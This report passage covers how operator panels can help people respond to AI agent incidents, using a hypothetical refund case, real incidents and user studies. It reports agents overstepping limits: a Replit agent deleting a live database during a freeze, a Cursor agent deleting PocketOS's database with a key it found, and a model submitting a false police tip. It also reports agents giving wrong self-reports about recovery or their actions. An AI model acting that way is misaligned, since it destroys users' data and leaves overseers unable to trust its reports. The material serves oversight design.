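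The search can show how common the pattern is. If the operator checks *n* other refunds and finds no more splits, she can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, provided those refunds are typical of the rest. Finding none in 3,000 refunds would put the rate below 1 in 1,000. But 40 agents working at the pace of the 12 in the original incident would issue 1,800 refunds an hour, and could still split nearly two of them.

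A real case from July 2026 has the same structure. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police website, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic disclosed a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. No harm was reported in either case, but they suggest that agents in this kind of exercise will sometimes send real forms to real institutions. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this less likely. An operator running the same exercise would have had reason to pause it after the first tip, even though that tip never reached the police.

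## What to do next: presenting the available responses

At 09:20 the refund operator has an incident at the top of her queue and about 14 minutes to act. The response panel has to show her the available responses, the downsides of each and how to tell whether it worked.

### Eight responses in order of force

The tables below list the responses from the gentlest to the most forceful. Handing over comes last because the operator can combine it with any of the others.

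| Response | Expected effect | Side effects | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Shows whether the problem is growing | Harm continues meanwhile | The decision is; the harm may not be |
| Ask for more evidence | Narrows down the cause or the reach | Harm continues, and the check takes someone's time | As for watching |
| Restrict permissions | The agent keeps working but can't take the harmful action | Tasks that need that action wait or fail | Yes, quickly |
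| Pause one agent | Stops all of that agent's work | Its customers wait, and a task may stop halfway | Usually, though some tasks must restart |
| Pause a group | Stops every agent that may share the fault | Healthy agents stop too | As for one agent |
| Revoke credentials | Nobody can use the key, including an intruder | Other programs that use the key stop working | No, staff must issue a new key |
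| Undo completed actions | Reduces harm already done | May overwrite good work done since | Often not |
| Hand over | Someone with more authority or knowledge decides | Delay while that person catches up | Yes |

| Response | Who might order it | Time limit to show | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Operator | When to stop watching and act | The count of harmful actions stays flat |
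| Ask for more evidence | Operator | How long the answer will take | A causal status changes |
| Restrict permissions | Operator | When harm becomes irreversible | The receiving system refuses a test request |
| Pause one agent | Operator | As above | No new actions in records the agent can't edit |
| Pause a group | Operator, or a manager for a large group | As above | As above, for every agent in the group |
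| Revoke credentials | Security staff | How long an intruder could keep using the key | The old key fails |
| Undo completed actions | The owner of the data or money | When the undo option expires | The system that holds the data or money confirms each reversal |
| Hand over | Operator | How long the new person has left | A named person accepts |

A company should settle the second column before an incident. In the air-traffic example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), controllers make immediate decisions for their own sectors, while supervisors decide whether to switch the AI system on or off. If the operator needs someone's approval, the panel should show that person's name and availability, because a five-minute search for a manager would take a third of her time.

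The panel should show the consequences of watching or asking for evidence, because both look harmless. Until 09:34, each minute of delay in the refund incident adds seven or eight payments to cancel, or about 45 seconds of work. After 09:34, there isn't time to cancel them all, and each further minute lets another 17 or 18 excessive payments go out, costing about £2,100.

The system that receives the agent's requests has to enforce any restriction. An instruction in the prompt is much weaker, because the agent can ignore it. A status display may mark an agent as quarantined, but the operator still needs to see that the payment system is refusing its refund requests.

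Some responses interfere with others. Replit, which makes a coding agent and hosts the apps people build with it, warns that customers who change a database's credentials may be unable to view its earlier history. An operator who revokes credentials to stop an intruder could therefore make it harder to see what the intruder changed. The panel should show such a conflict next to the button for the response that causes it.

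Undoing damage also needs a fixed procedure. *AIR* (2026), which describes an incident-response system for agents, found that when agents had to repair their own damage without structured steps, they succeeded substantially less often and took longer. In the refund incident, the payment system should cancel the payments using a checked list, and nobody should ask the 12 agents to correct their own mistakes.

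### Replit: the agent was wrong about recovery

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. During a freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune reported. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data.

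According to SaaStr, the agent had claimed that it destroyed every version of the database, and this claim nearly prevented the recovery. SaaStr calls the claim a lie, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. That is enough to explain the error without any intent to deceive. In a statement quoted by The Stack, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that there were backups and a one-click restore for the whole project.

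The panel should get its recovery options from the system that holds the data, because an agent's claim that recovery is impossible is a self-report and may be wrong. An operator who believes it may give up while there is still time to undo the action.

Replit's current documentation for restoring a live database covers nearly everything an operator needs to know before pressing the button:

| What the operator needs | What Replit tells the user |
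|---|---|
| Expected effect | The live data return to how they were at a chosen second |
| Side effects | Connected apps may lose their connection briefly; the app's code does not change |
| Reversibility | The user can go back further afterwards, but not forward |
| Who may do it | People with permission to edit the database |
| Time left | 7 days by default, or up to 28 on some plans |
| A way to check first | A read-only view of the data at the chosen time |

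The read-only view is especially useful because it lets someone confirm that the lost records are there before replacing anything. For the refunds, the equivalent is a list of the 150 payments the system is about to cancel, with each amount beside the limit.

### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete a database

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a key that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. According to Crane, one request to Railway, the company's hosting provider, deleted the volume in nine seconds.

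No operator could have read an alert and pressed a stop button in that time. Fast, irreversible actions need containment that works without a person. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software, as it already had for deletions from its dashboard, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, and keys limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer keys with narrower access, but concedes that its setup process didn't make the choice obvious.

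The retailer could give its payment system a similar safeguard. A rule that automatically suspended refunds after five over-limit payments would have taken effect about 40 seconds into the incident, with about £600 at stake. A false alarm would make some customers wait for their refunds until a person checked it, so automatic containment works best when it is easy to reverse.

After a nine-second deletion, the operator mainly needs the screen to help with recovery. Crane contacted Railway's leaders within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. He restored a three-month-old backup so that his customers could work, and spent a day helping them rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still being billed but no longer had accounts in the restored database. Railway later recovered the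 data, as it confirmed to Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*).

In this case the provider's own screen was also misleading. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, although Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. Earlier that month, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had told another customer that the same kind of deletion was immediate and permanent. A recovery panel should therefore distinguish "permanently lost" from "no copy found yet". For PocketOS, it could have shown:

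| Recovery option | Status soon after the deletion |
|---|---|
| Undo the deletion | Not available for requests made by software |
| Recent backups | Appear deleted; provider to confirm |
| Provider's offsite copies | **Unknown**; provider to confirm |
| Three-month-old backup | Available; leaves a three-month gap |
| Payment, calendar and email records | Available; staff must rebuild bookings by hand |

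This would have shown Crane what to ask for, and that the old backup might be only a temporary measure, though it wouldn't have made Railway answer sooner. Anyone who restores an old copy in this situation should record any changes made afterwards, because staff may have to merge them with the full data.

### An AI-written brief with a recommended action

Software can also suggest a response. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product, handles alarms about its own service. Early one Sunday morning, an alarm showed that a model's responses were stalling. Within 14 minutes, an AI agent had investigated and posted a brief containing a diagnosis, the effect on customers, the explanations it had ruled out and a recommended action. The on-call engineer read the brief and replied with a one-sentence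 decision.

Kiro limits the investigating agent to read-only access to Amazon's cloud accounts, and 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. Every claim in a brief links to the query behind it. On ambiguous questions, the system queries models from three providers and collects more evidence when they disagree. All this comes from the company's own report about a product it sells, and one successful night isn't enough to show how often the recommendations are right.

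Kiro's brief would also have been slow for the refund incident. An investigation that started at 09:20 and took as long would have finished 25 seconds before the 09:34 deadline.

An independent field study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), better shows what experienced staff do with such recommendations. The researchers built an AI assistant for a university's security team and compared its draft reports with those the analysts filed on 108 alerts.

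| Part of the AI's draft | Share of alerts where analysts kept it |
|---|---|
| Text, in whole or in part | 91% |
| Verdict | 67% |
| Recommended action | 69% |

On the other 34 alerts, analysts removed the proposed action and recommended none. They never added a stronger one. They often had information the assistant lacked. For example, the assistant was unsure about 15 alerts caused by a type of internet tunnel that students at the university commonly set up, and analysts closed them as harmless. In two cases, staff had already taken the recommended action, so a response panel should also list what people have already done.

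Analysts used the assistant much more after it began attaching screenshots of its sources, which they could check at a glance. But only three of the 108 alerts date from before that change, so the comparison is weak. The study also had no independent check of who was right, and the analysts may have been wrong to remove some of the actions.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists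 a reason to trust the rest.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples, saw an AI's answer and could then revise their own. They abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%, and corrected a mistake in 29. Time pressure didn't make these wrong changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the mammogram figures, because the 560 cases include ones in which the AI was right.

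People can also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. When an AI contradicted their first answer, both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. In the refund incident, an operator might ignore a sound recommendation to suspend refunds.

Timing may explain part of the difference. The cadets and medical experts had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which makes people less likely to adopt a wrong answer from it. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, found something similar in 35 clinicians who made emergency decisions about simulated patients under time pressure. Recommendations appeared only after the case description, and a quarter were wrong. Clinicians viewed a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions but switched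 to a wrong answer afterwards in only two of them.

Recommendations still helped these clinicians overall. Their odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with an information summary and a recommendation as with no AI support. The summary alone did not clearly improve their odds, but the study couldn't establish that the summary and recommendation together were better than the summary alone.

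A recommendation can also change how much evidence people require, even if they are right equally often. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of words contained a particular theme. Some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others could explore the evidence without one. The researchers measured each person's threshold for answering "yes":

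threshold = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real themes a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false themes they accept. Z converts each rate to a position on a normal curve. A person with a lower threshold says "yes" on less evidence.

| | Recommendation | Evidence without a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 28.9 seconds | 48.5 seconds |
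| Threshold compared with no AI | 0.19 lower | No significant difference |
| Overall accuracy | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Adding an explanation to the recommendation lowered the threshold further, bringing the total drop to 0.34. The participants were solving word puzzles, so these numbers may not carry over to incidents. If the pattern does, recommending a pause would lead to more unnecessary pauses and fewer missed ones. That is a reasonable trade for suspending refunds, which the operator can reverse in a minute, but a bad one for deleting data.

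### One recommendation, a ranked list or unranked options

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared several ways of presenting options to 32 airline pilots who had to choose an alternative airport. One version ranked the airports and recommended up to three. Another, available throughout the flight, highlighted possible problems without ranking the airports. A third combined the two, and a fourth had no AI support.

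In one scenario, Hamburg airport had closed and the AI's top recommendation was Hanover. The AI did not take into account that Hanover was filling up with other diverted flights. The table shows how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover |
|---|---|
| Ranked recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Unranked options with highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |
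| No AI support | 1 of 8 |

Only the difference between ranked recommendations and no AI support was statistically significant, and the groups were very small. The system highlighted slightly wet runways in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. Colouring "pause all agents" red in a response panel could similarly discourage operators from choosing it.

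Pilots given ranked recommendations were no faster than those given highlights. In a medical emergency, pilots with both were about 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence for this difference was weak. The pilots with both had been able to plan during normal flight, so the recommendation often confirmed a choice they had already prepared. Operators could likewise decide in advance what to do if refunds exceed the limit.

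Simply adding a second option may not keep operators from relying on a wrong AI suggestion. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that people relied on wrong suggestions about as often with a contrasting alternative as without one. This held even when they had made their own choice first, possibly because the explanation argued directly against that choice.

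Another approach is to remove poor options and leave the rest unranked. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, using a game about fighting wildfires with 1,600 players. An AI scored the possible actions from 0 to 1, and players could choose only those that scored close enough to the best. They did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the AI.

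The result depends on the margin, which is how far an option's score can fall below the best score before the option is hidden. At a margin of zero the AI effectively decides, and at a margin of one the person has every option. The study used data from 16,000 games, and no retailer will have that many refund incidents to learn from. An operator view can still remove impossible options, such as cancelling a payment that has already been sent. It shouldn't remove an option merely because a model gives it a low score, since the operator may know something the model doesn't.

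| Format | Main advantage | Main risk | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Fast to act on | The operator may not look for what the software missed | An urgent response that is easy to reverse |
| Ranked list | Shows that alternatives exist | The top option still attracts most attention | Choosing where to investigate first |
| Unranked options | The operator has to compare them | Slower, and harder for a beginner | Responses that are hard to reverse |

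The retailer could combine these formats. The panel would recommend one quick containment step and show the reason for it, along with any important fact that nobody has checked. It would list the other responses in their usual order of force. For an irreversible response, it would show the evidence first and reveal its recommendation only after the operator had chosen. If this took her 20 seconds longer, as in Benk and Miller's experiment, the agents would make two or three more overpayments, all still cancellable.

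PagerDuty's ranked list of next steps is a reasonable format for an investigation, where trying the wrong step first only wastes time. In any format, rejecting a recommendation should take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A panel where accepting takes one click but rejecting requires a form would encourage the same behaviour.

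### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
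- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The "safe state" matters for agents because they can stop halfway through a task. If an agent cancels a customer's old payment and someone pauses the agent before it issues the corrected one, the customer receives nothing. A good stop command would finish or reverse both actions, and the panel would list any task the command couldn't complete.

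The Act also requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A stop button would be of little use if the operator weren't allowed to press it. Article 14 doesn't prescribe a layout or a maximum time for stopping, so a company could provide a working button and still fail to stop a nine-second deletion in time.

These duties are among the postponed high-risk rules, so they apply from December 2027 at the earliest. The list is a sensible minimum for the retailer's panel, even if the duties never cover its refund agents.

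### The options for the refund incident

Suppose each of the retailer's 40 agents serves one customer a minute, and the payment system can withdraw the whole bank batch with a single request. The operator's main options at 09:20 would be:

| Response | Effect on the overpayments | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause all 40 agents | Stops new ones, whatever the cause | 400 customers get no answer in ten minutes |
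| Suspend refunds on all 40 | Stops new ones, whatever the cause | At least 90 refund requests wait in ten minutes; other customers get answers |
| Pause the 12 known agents | Stops those 12 only | 120 customers wait in ten minutes, or move to the other 28 agents |
| Disable the lookup tool | May stop new ones if the outdated policy is to blame | No agent can check the refund policy |
| Cancel the 150 over-limit payments | Stops that money leaving, but not new overpayments | 15 minutes of processing; staff must contact 150 customers |
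| Withdraw the whole batch | Stops all waiting payments, but not new ones | Also delays the 30 correct refunds |

Pausing only the 12 agents may not stop the overpayments, even though it looks like the most precise response. If their customers move to the other 28 agents, and some of those also have the outdated policy, the overpayments will continue. The operator can choose this option safely once someone has checked the policy version on those 28.

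Disabling the lookup tool targets the best-supported cause, but an agent that has already looked up the outdated policy still has it in its prompt. Other agents may refuse every refund or guess at a limit when the lookup fails. Unless developers have tested how agents behave without the tool, the panel should mark that behavior as unknown.

Suspending refunds on all 40 agents is the best first step because it works whichever explanation is right and lets the agents keep answering other questions. If the operator does this at 09:22, there will be about 165 excessive payments, and cancelling them at ten a minute will take until about 09:39.

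Withdrawing the batch is the fallback if she is late. If refunds continued until 09:50, there would be 375 excessive payments, and cancelling them individually would stop only 100 before the bank's cut-off. The other 275 would cost the retailer £33,000. Withdrawing the batch would stop all 375, but would also delay 75 correct refunds.

The panel could present the decision like this:

| Response | Who may order it | Deadline | Reversible? | How to tell it worked |
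|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommended first: suspend refunds on all 40 agents** | Operator | 09:34, or 09:27 if all 40 are affected | Yes, within a minute | The payment system refuses a test refund, and no new refunds appear |
| **Then: cancel the over-limit payments** | Operator, with approval from finance | Start as soon as refunds stop | Staff can reissue them | Confirmed cancellations: 0 of 150 |
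| Fallback: withdraw the whole batch | Finance manager | Before 10:00 | Staff can resubmit the correct payments | The bank confirms that it has no batch to process |
| Check the policy version on the other 28 agents | Operator | No deadline once refunds stop | Nothing to reverse | All 28 versions known |

Both counts in the cancellation row should update as the operator works. If she suspends refunds at 09:22 and the row still shows "0 of 165" at 09:25, she can phone the finance manager while there is time to withdraw the batch.

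## Do such views help? User studies and how to test one

The retailer's operator view is invented, so nobody has measured whether operators respond better with it. Researchers have tested several real screens for overseeing agents, and people generally work faster with the better ones, but it is less clear whether they catch more mistakes.

### Checking an agent's finished answer

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, which uses a web browser on a person's behalf and lists its steps with screenshots and summaries.

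In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering food, believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

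For the second study, the researchers designed three ways to summarise a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A citation summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
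|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary had its own three tasks, and the specification's may have been easier. Participants also spent about a third longer on the specification. But their explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A refund agent that looks up the policy and then issues a payment would also look reasonable, even if the payment was wrong.

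The third study tested a screen that linked a specification to the full list of steps. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this screen and four with a version of the ordinary Magentic-UI display. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers reported effect sizes, which put differences in seconds, percentages and ratings on a common scale:

effect size = (average with the new screen − average with the old one) / standard deviation

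By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Ordinary display | New screen | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken, when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence out of 7, when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The interval for time includes zero, so the new screen may not have made people faster. The accuracy result is also weaker than it looks, because the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each screen. Accuracy improved only because participants rejected two right answers with the ordinary screen and none with the new one.

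The rise in confidence is the most worrying result, although a sample of 12 people is too small to establish its size. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements caused it. They wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so it partly repeated the agent's self-report in a more convincing format, and a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. The refund panels avoid this problem by taking amounts from the payment system and the limit from an independent copy.

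### When a diagram helps

A diagram worked much better in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The tool it tested, Trace2Flow, turns a finished run into a graph of how data passed from step to step, and users can open each step to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs that contained an error. They judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

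The benefit depended on the kind of error. In one task, the prompt had swapped the destinations of two groups of news articles. The graph showed each group going to the wrong place, and correct judgments rose from 1 in 6 to 5 in 6. In another, the agent had accepted a fictional location on a CV as a place in Europe. That mistake was in a document's content, and correct judgments rose only from 2 in 6 to 3 in 6. A refund agent that overpaid would produce the same graph as one that paid correctly, so a diagram of its steps probably wouldn't help the operator much.

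People did best when they compared sources, for example by checking the prompt against the output. They judged 17 of 23 such sessions correctly, compared with 1 of 10 when they looked only at the output. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so comparing may not explain the whole difference. Still, this is a good reason to put each refund amount beside the current limit, so the operator doesn't have to look for both.

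Every run in the study contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The graph may have made people better at recognising errors, or just more suspicious.

User preferences don't settle whether these views help either. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), 18 of 20 participants volunteered that diagrams of an agent's run were extremely helpful or essential, which is useful to know but doesn't measure accuracy.

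### Finding facts in a long record

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a screen for people who run several agents at once. It draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office and offers several views of its run, from a timeline to a detailed technical log. Eight participants each answered questions about two recorded runs, using AgentGUI for one and the agent's existing dashboard for the other. The questions included how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced.

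Participants averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one participant's 50% score on the dashboard accounts for part of that gap. Both screens contained the same categories of information, and the quiz told people where to look, so the difference probably comes from the presentation.

Saving 55 seconds is useful to an operator who needs to find facts quickly. But the study's questions were chosen in advance, while the refund operator has to realise for herself that the amounts need checking. AgentGUI also has controls for redirecting an agent during a run, but Zhao and colleagues left testing them with live users to future work.

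### Silent and visible defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The programmers had to decide for themselves what to check. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made the required tests fail and came with a comment exposing the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the required tests did not catch. The instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functionality.

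Participants easily identified the visible defects, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
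| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects by less direct routes.)

The largest drop is between making any check and making a relevant one. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Telling people to be more careful is unlikely to help if they don't know which check to make. An operator view can make the relevant check for them, as the refund panel does when it compares every payment with the limit.

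A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds, an operator may examine the next incident closely after an obvious fault, then relax after one false alarm.

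### Supervising agents while they work

The closest evidence to the refund operator's job comes from Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 experiment with 647 customer-service workers. The company randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that handled simple customer chats, while they still handled the harder ones themselves. Monitoring software flagged chats that seemed to be failing, and workers could also take over unprompted.

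The table compares 11,069 chats that the agent handled under supervision with similar chats that people handled from start to finish. Customers rated chats from 1 to 5.

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Duration | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44% | 19% longer | No clear difference |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower |
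| Worker took over without a flag | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower |
| Nobody took over | 35% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower |

Workers who took over from the agent after a frustration flag also replied more slowly and sent fewer messages. Those flags tended to come late in the chat. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention works better, because the worker still sees a chance to fix the problem.

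The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of timing. Alibaba assigned the workers at random, but not the kinds of chat. Chats entered the second row because the customer was already unhappy, while the similar chats handled by people included many satisfied customers. Some of the 0.93 drop would probably have appeared regardless of who took over or when. The agent also dates from 2024, and a current one might need people to take over less often.

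The experiment did not compare different screens. Its alarms would probably have missed the refund incident, because the refund agents complete every request and overpaid customers have little reason to be frustrated.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) also studied live supervision. Participants watched an agent use websites that contained manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising the agent. But the screen showed the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other, so participants had to divide their attention. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent made its choices.

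*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* involved real on-call operators during two eight-week phases of work on a live service. But the AI agent in that study was helping with the incidents and had not caused them.

### What older kinds of automation suggest

Researchers in aviation and defence have spent longer studying people who supervise automation, and giving those people more information has had mixed effects. In the experiment with the closed Hamburg airport, for example, half the pilots in one group overlooked the traffic at Hanover even though possible problems were highlighted.

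*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) divides what an automated system can reveal into its current state, its reasons and its plans, to match Endsley's three levels of awareness. It recommends showing reasons and plans to people doing unfamiliar work, but warns that too much information can impair performance when time is short. The refund operator is doing unfamiliar work with little time, so the best compromise is probably a short statement of the cause and the forecast, with a link to the reasoning.

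People lose awareness when automation does most of the work, so a test of an operator view should start with an operator who has been doing something else. Someone who has been watching the agents for ten minutes already knows things that a real operator wouldn't.

Ordinary acceptance testing is unlikely to fill the gap. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* examined 240 documented testing practices and identified human supervision as one of the assumptions that agents weaken. It did not assess whether supervision works, because that requires experiments with people, and the practices it collected included none.

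### What nobody has tested

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared screens for operators responding to a live agent incident. The table shows how close existing studies come to doing this. It includes ParallelPilot, the dashboard for people running several coding agents, and VibeTrace, the graph of causes and effects.

| Study | People | Agents still working? | Tested whether people could tell good work from bad? | Compared screens? |
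|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | 12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trace2Flow | 20 | No | No, every run had an error | Yes |
| AgentGUI | 8 | No | No | Yes |
| VibeTrace | 20 | No | No | Yes |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | 36 | Between requests | Yes | No |
| ParallelPilot | 16 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | 647 | Yes | Not directly | No |

In most of these studies, participants examined finished work, so the problem did not get worse while they read. None had to decide whether to stop 40 agents before a bank deadline. Outside the Alibaba experiment, many participants were programmers or technology employees, who may cope better with a detailed record than operators from other backgrounds.

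*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* similarly criticizes research on AI oversight in general for being mostly either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. A company that wants to know whether its own view works will have to test it.

### Replaying incidents with known answers

The retailer could play recorded or invented incident data to an operator in real time. The response buttons would control a simulation, so no money would move. If she suspended refunds, the count would stop rising.

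A useful set of replays has to include mornings when nothing is wrong, and at least one agent whose self-report is misleading. This set has four real incidents and two false alarms:

| Replay | What is true | Correct response | Harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated policy | The lookup tool is at fault | Suspend refunds on all 40 agents | Restore the old prompt and close the incident |
| Generous prompt | The policy is current, and the new prompt causes the overpayments | Suspend refunds on all 40 agents | Replace the policy and close the incident |
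| Misleading self-report | An agent reports cancelling 150 payments, but the payment system confirms only 40 | Cancel the other 110 | Close the incident |
| Lost data | Overpayments continue, but the screen stopped receiving them at 09:12 | Suspend refunds and check the payment system | Mark the incident as contained |
| New limit | Finance has raised the limit, and the monitor still uses the old one | Confirm the limit and let the payments go | Cancel correct refunds |
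| Busy sale | Refunds have doubled, all within the limit | Leave the agents running | Pause all 40 agents |

People who didn't design the screen should agree on the correct responses before anyone takes the test. They should also allow for reasonable caution in the scoring. Suspending refunds for three minutes while confirming the new limit is a minor mistake and should count much less against an operator than cancelling payments that customers are owed.

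Companies can find ideas for other replays in published collections. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. For coding agents, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides 500 code changes that pass the existing tests but alter documented behaviour. Each comes with an explanation and supporting evidence, which human reviewers have checked. The researchers built the collection to test AI monitors, but a company could test people with the same changes.

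### Who takes the test, and what they compare

The participants should be people who would do the job, and not the developers who built the agents.

Each operator would handle six different replays, three with the view and three with the company's existing tools. Across the group, each replay should appear equally often on both screens, and half the operators should start with the view and half with the existing tools. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw their results after the first round, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. The retailer should therefore give no feedback until the end, or whichever screen comes second will look better.

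The comparison also has to be fair to the existing tools. If only the new view includes refund amounts, the test will measure the benefit of having the amounts, not the benefit of the view. The retailer should add a chart of refunds above the limit to the old dashboard and give operators equal practice with both. If the improved dashboard does just as well, the retailer can avoid paying for the new view.

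### Freezing the screen to ask questions

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, measures what an operator knows during a task. The experimenter stops the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, hides the screen and asks questions about the situation. The experimenter then compares the answers with the actual state of the simulation at that moment. Smith (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, calls these "freeze-probe" questions and notes that they cover both current and future states.

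For the outdated-policy replay, frozen at 09:20, the questions could be:

| Part of the view | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | How many refunds have exceeded the limit? | About 150 |
| What is happening now | Are overpayments still going out? | Yes |
| Why it happened | Which cause has someone confirmed? | None |
| Why it matters | What will the excess be at 10:00 at the present rate? | About £54,000 |
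| What to do next | When is the latest time to suspend refunds and still cancel every overpayment? | 09:34, or 09:27 if all 40 agents are affected |
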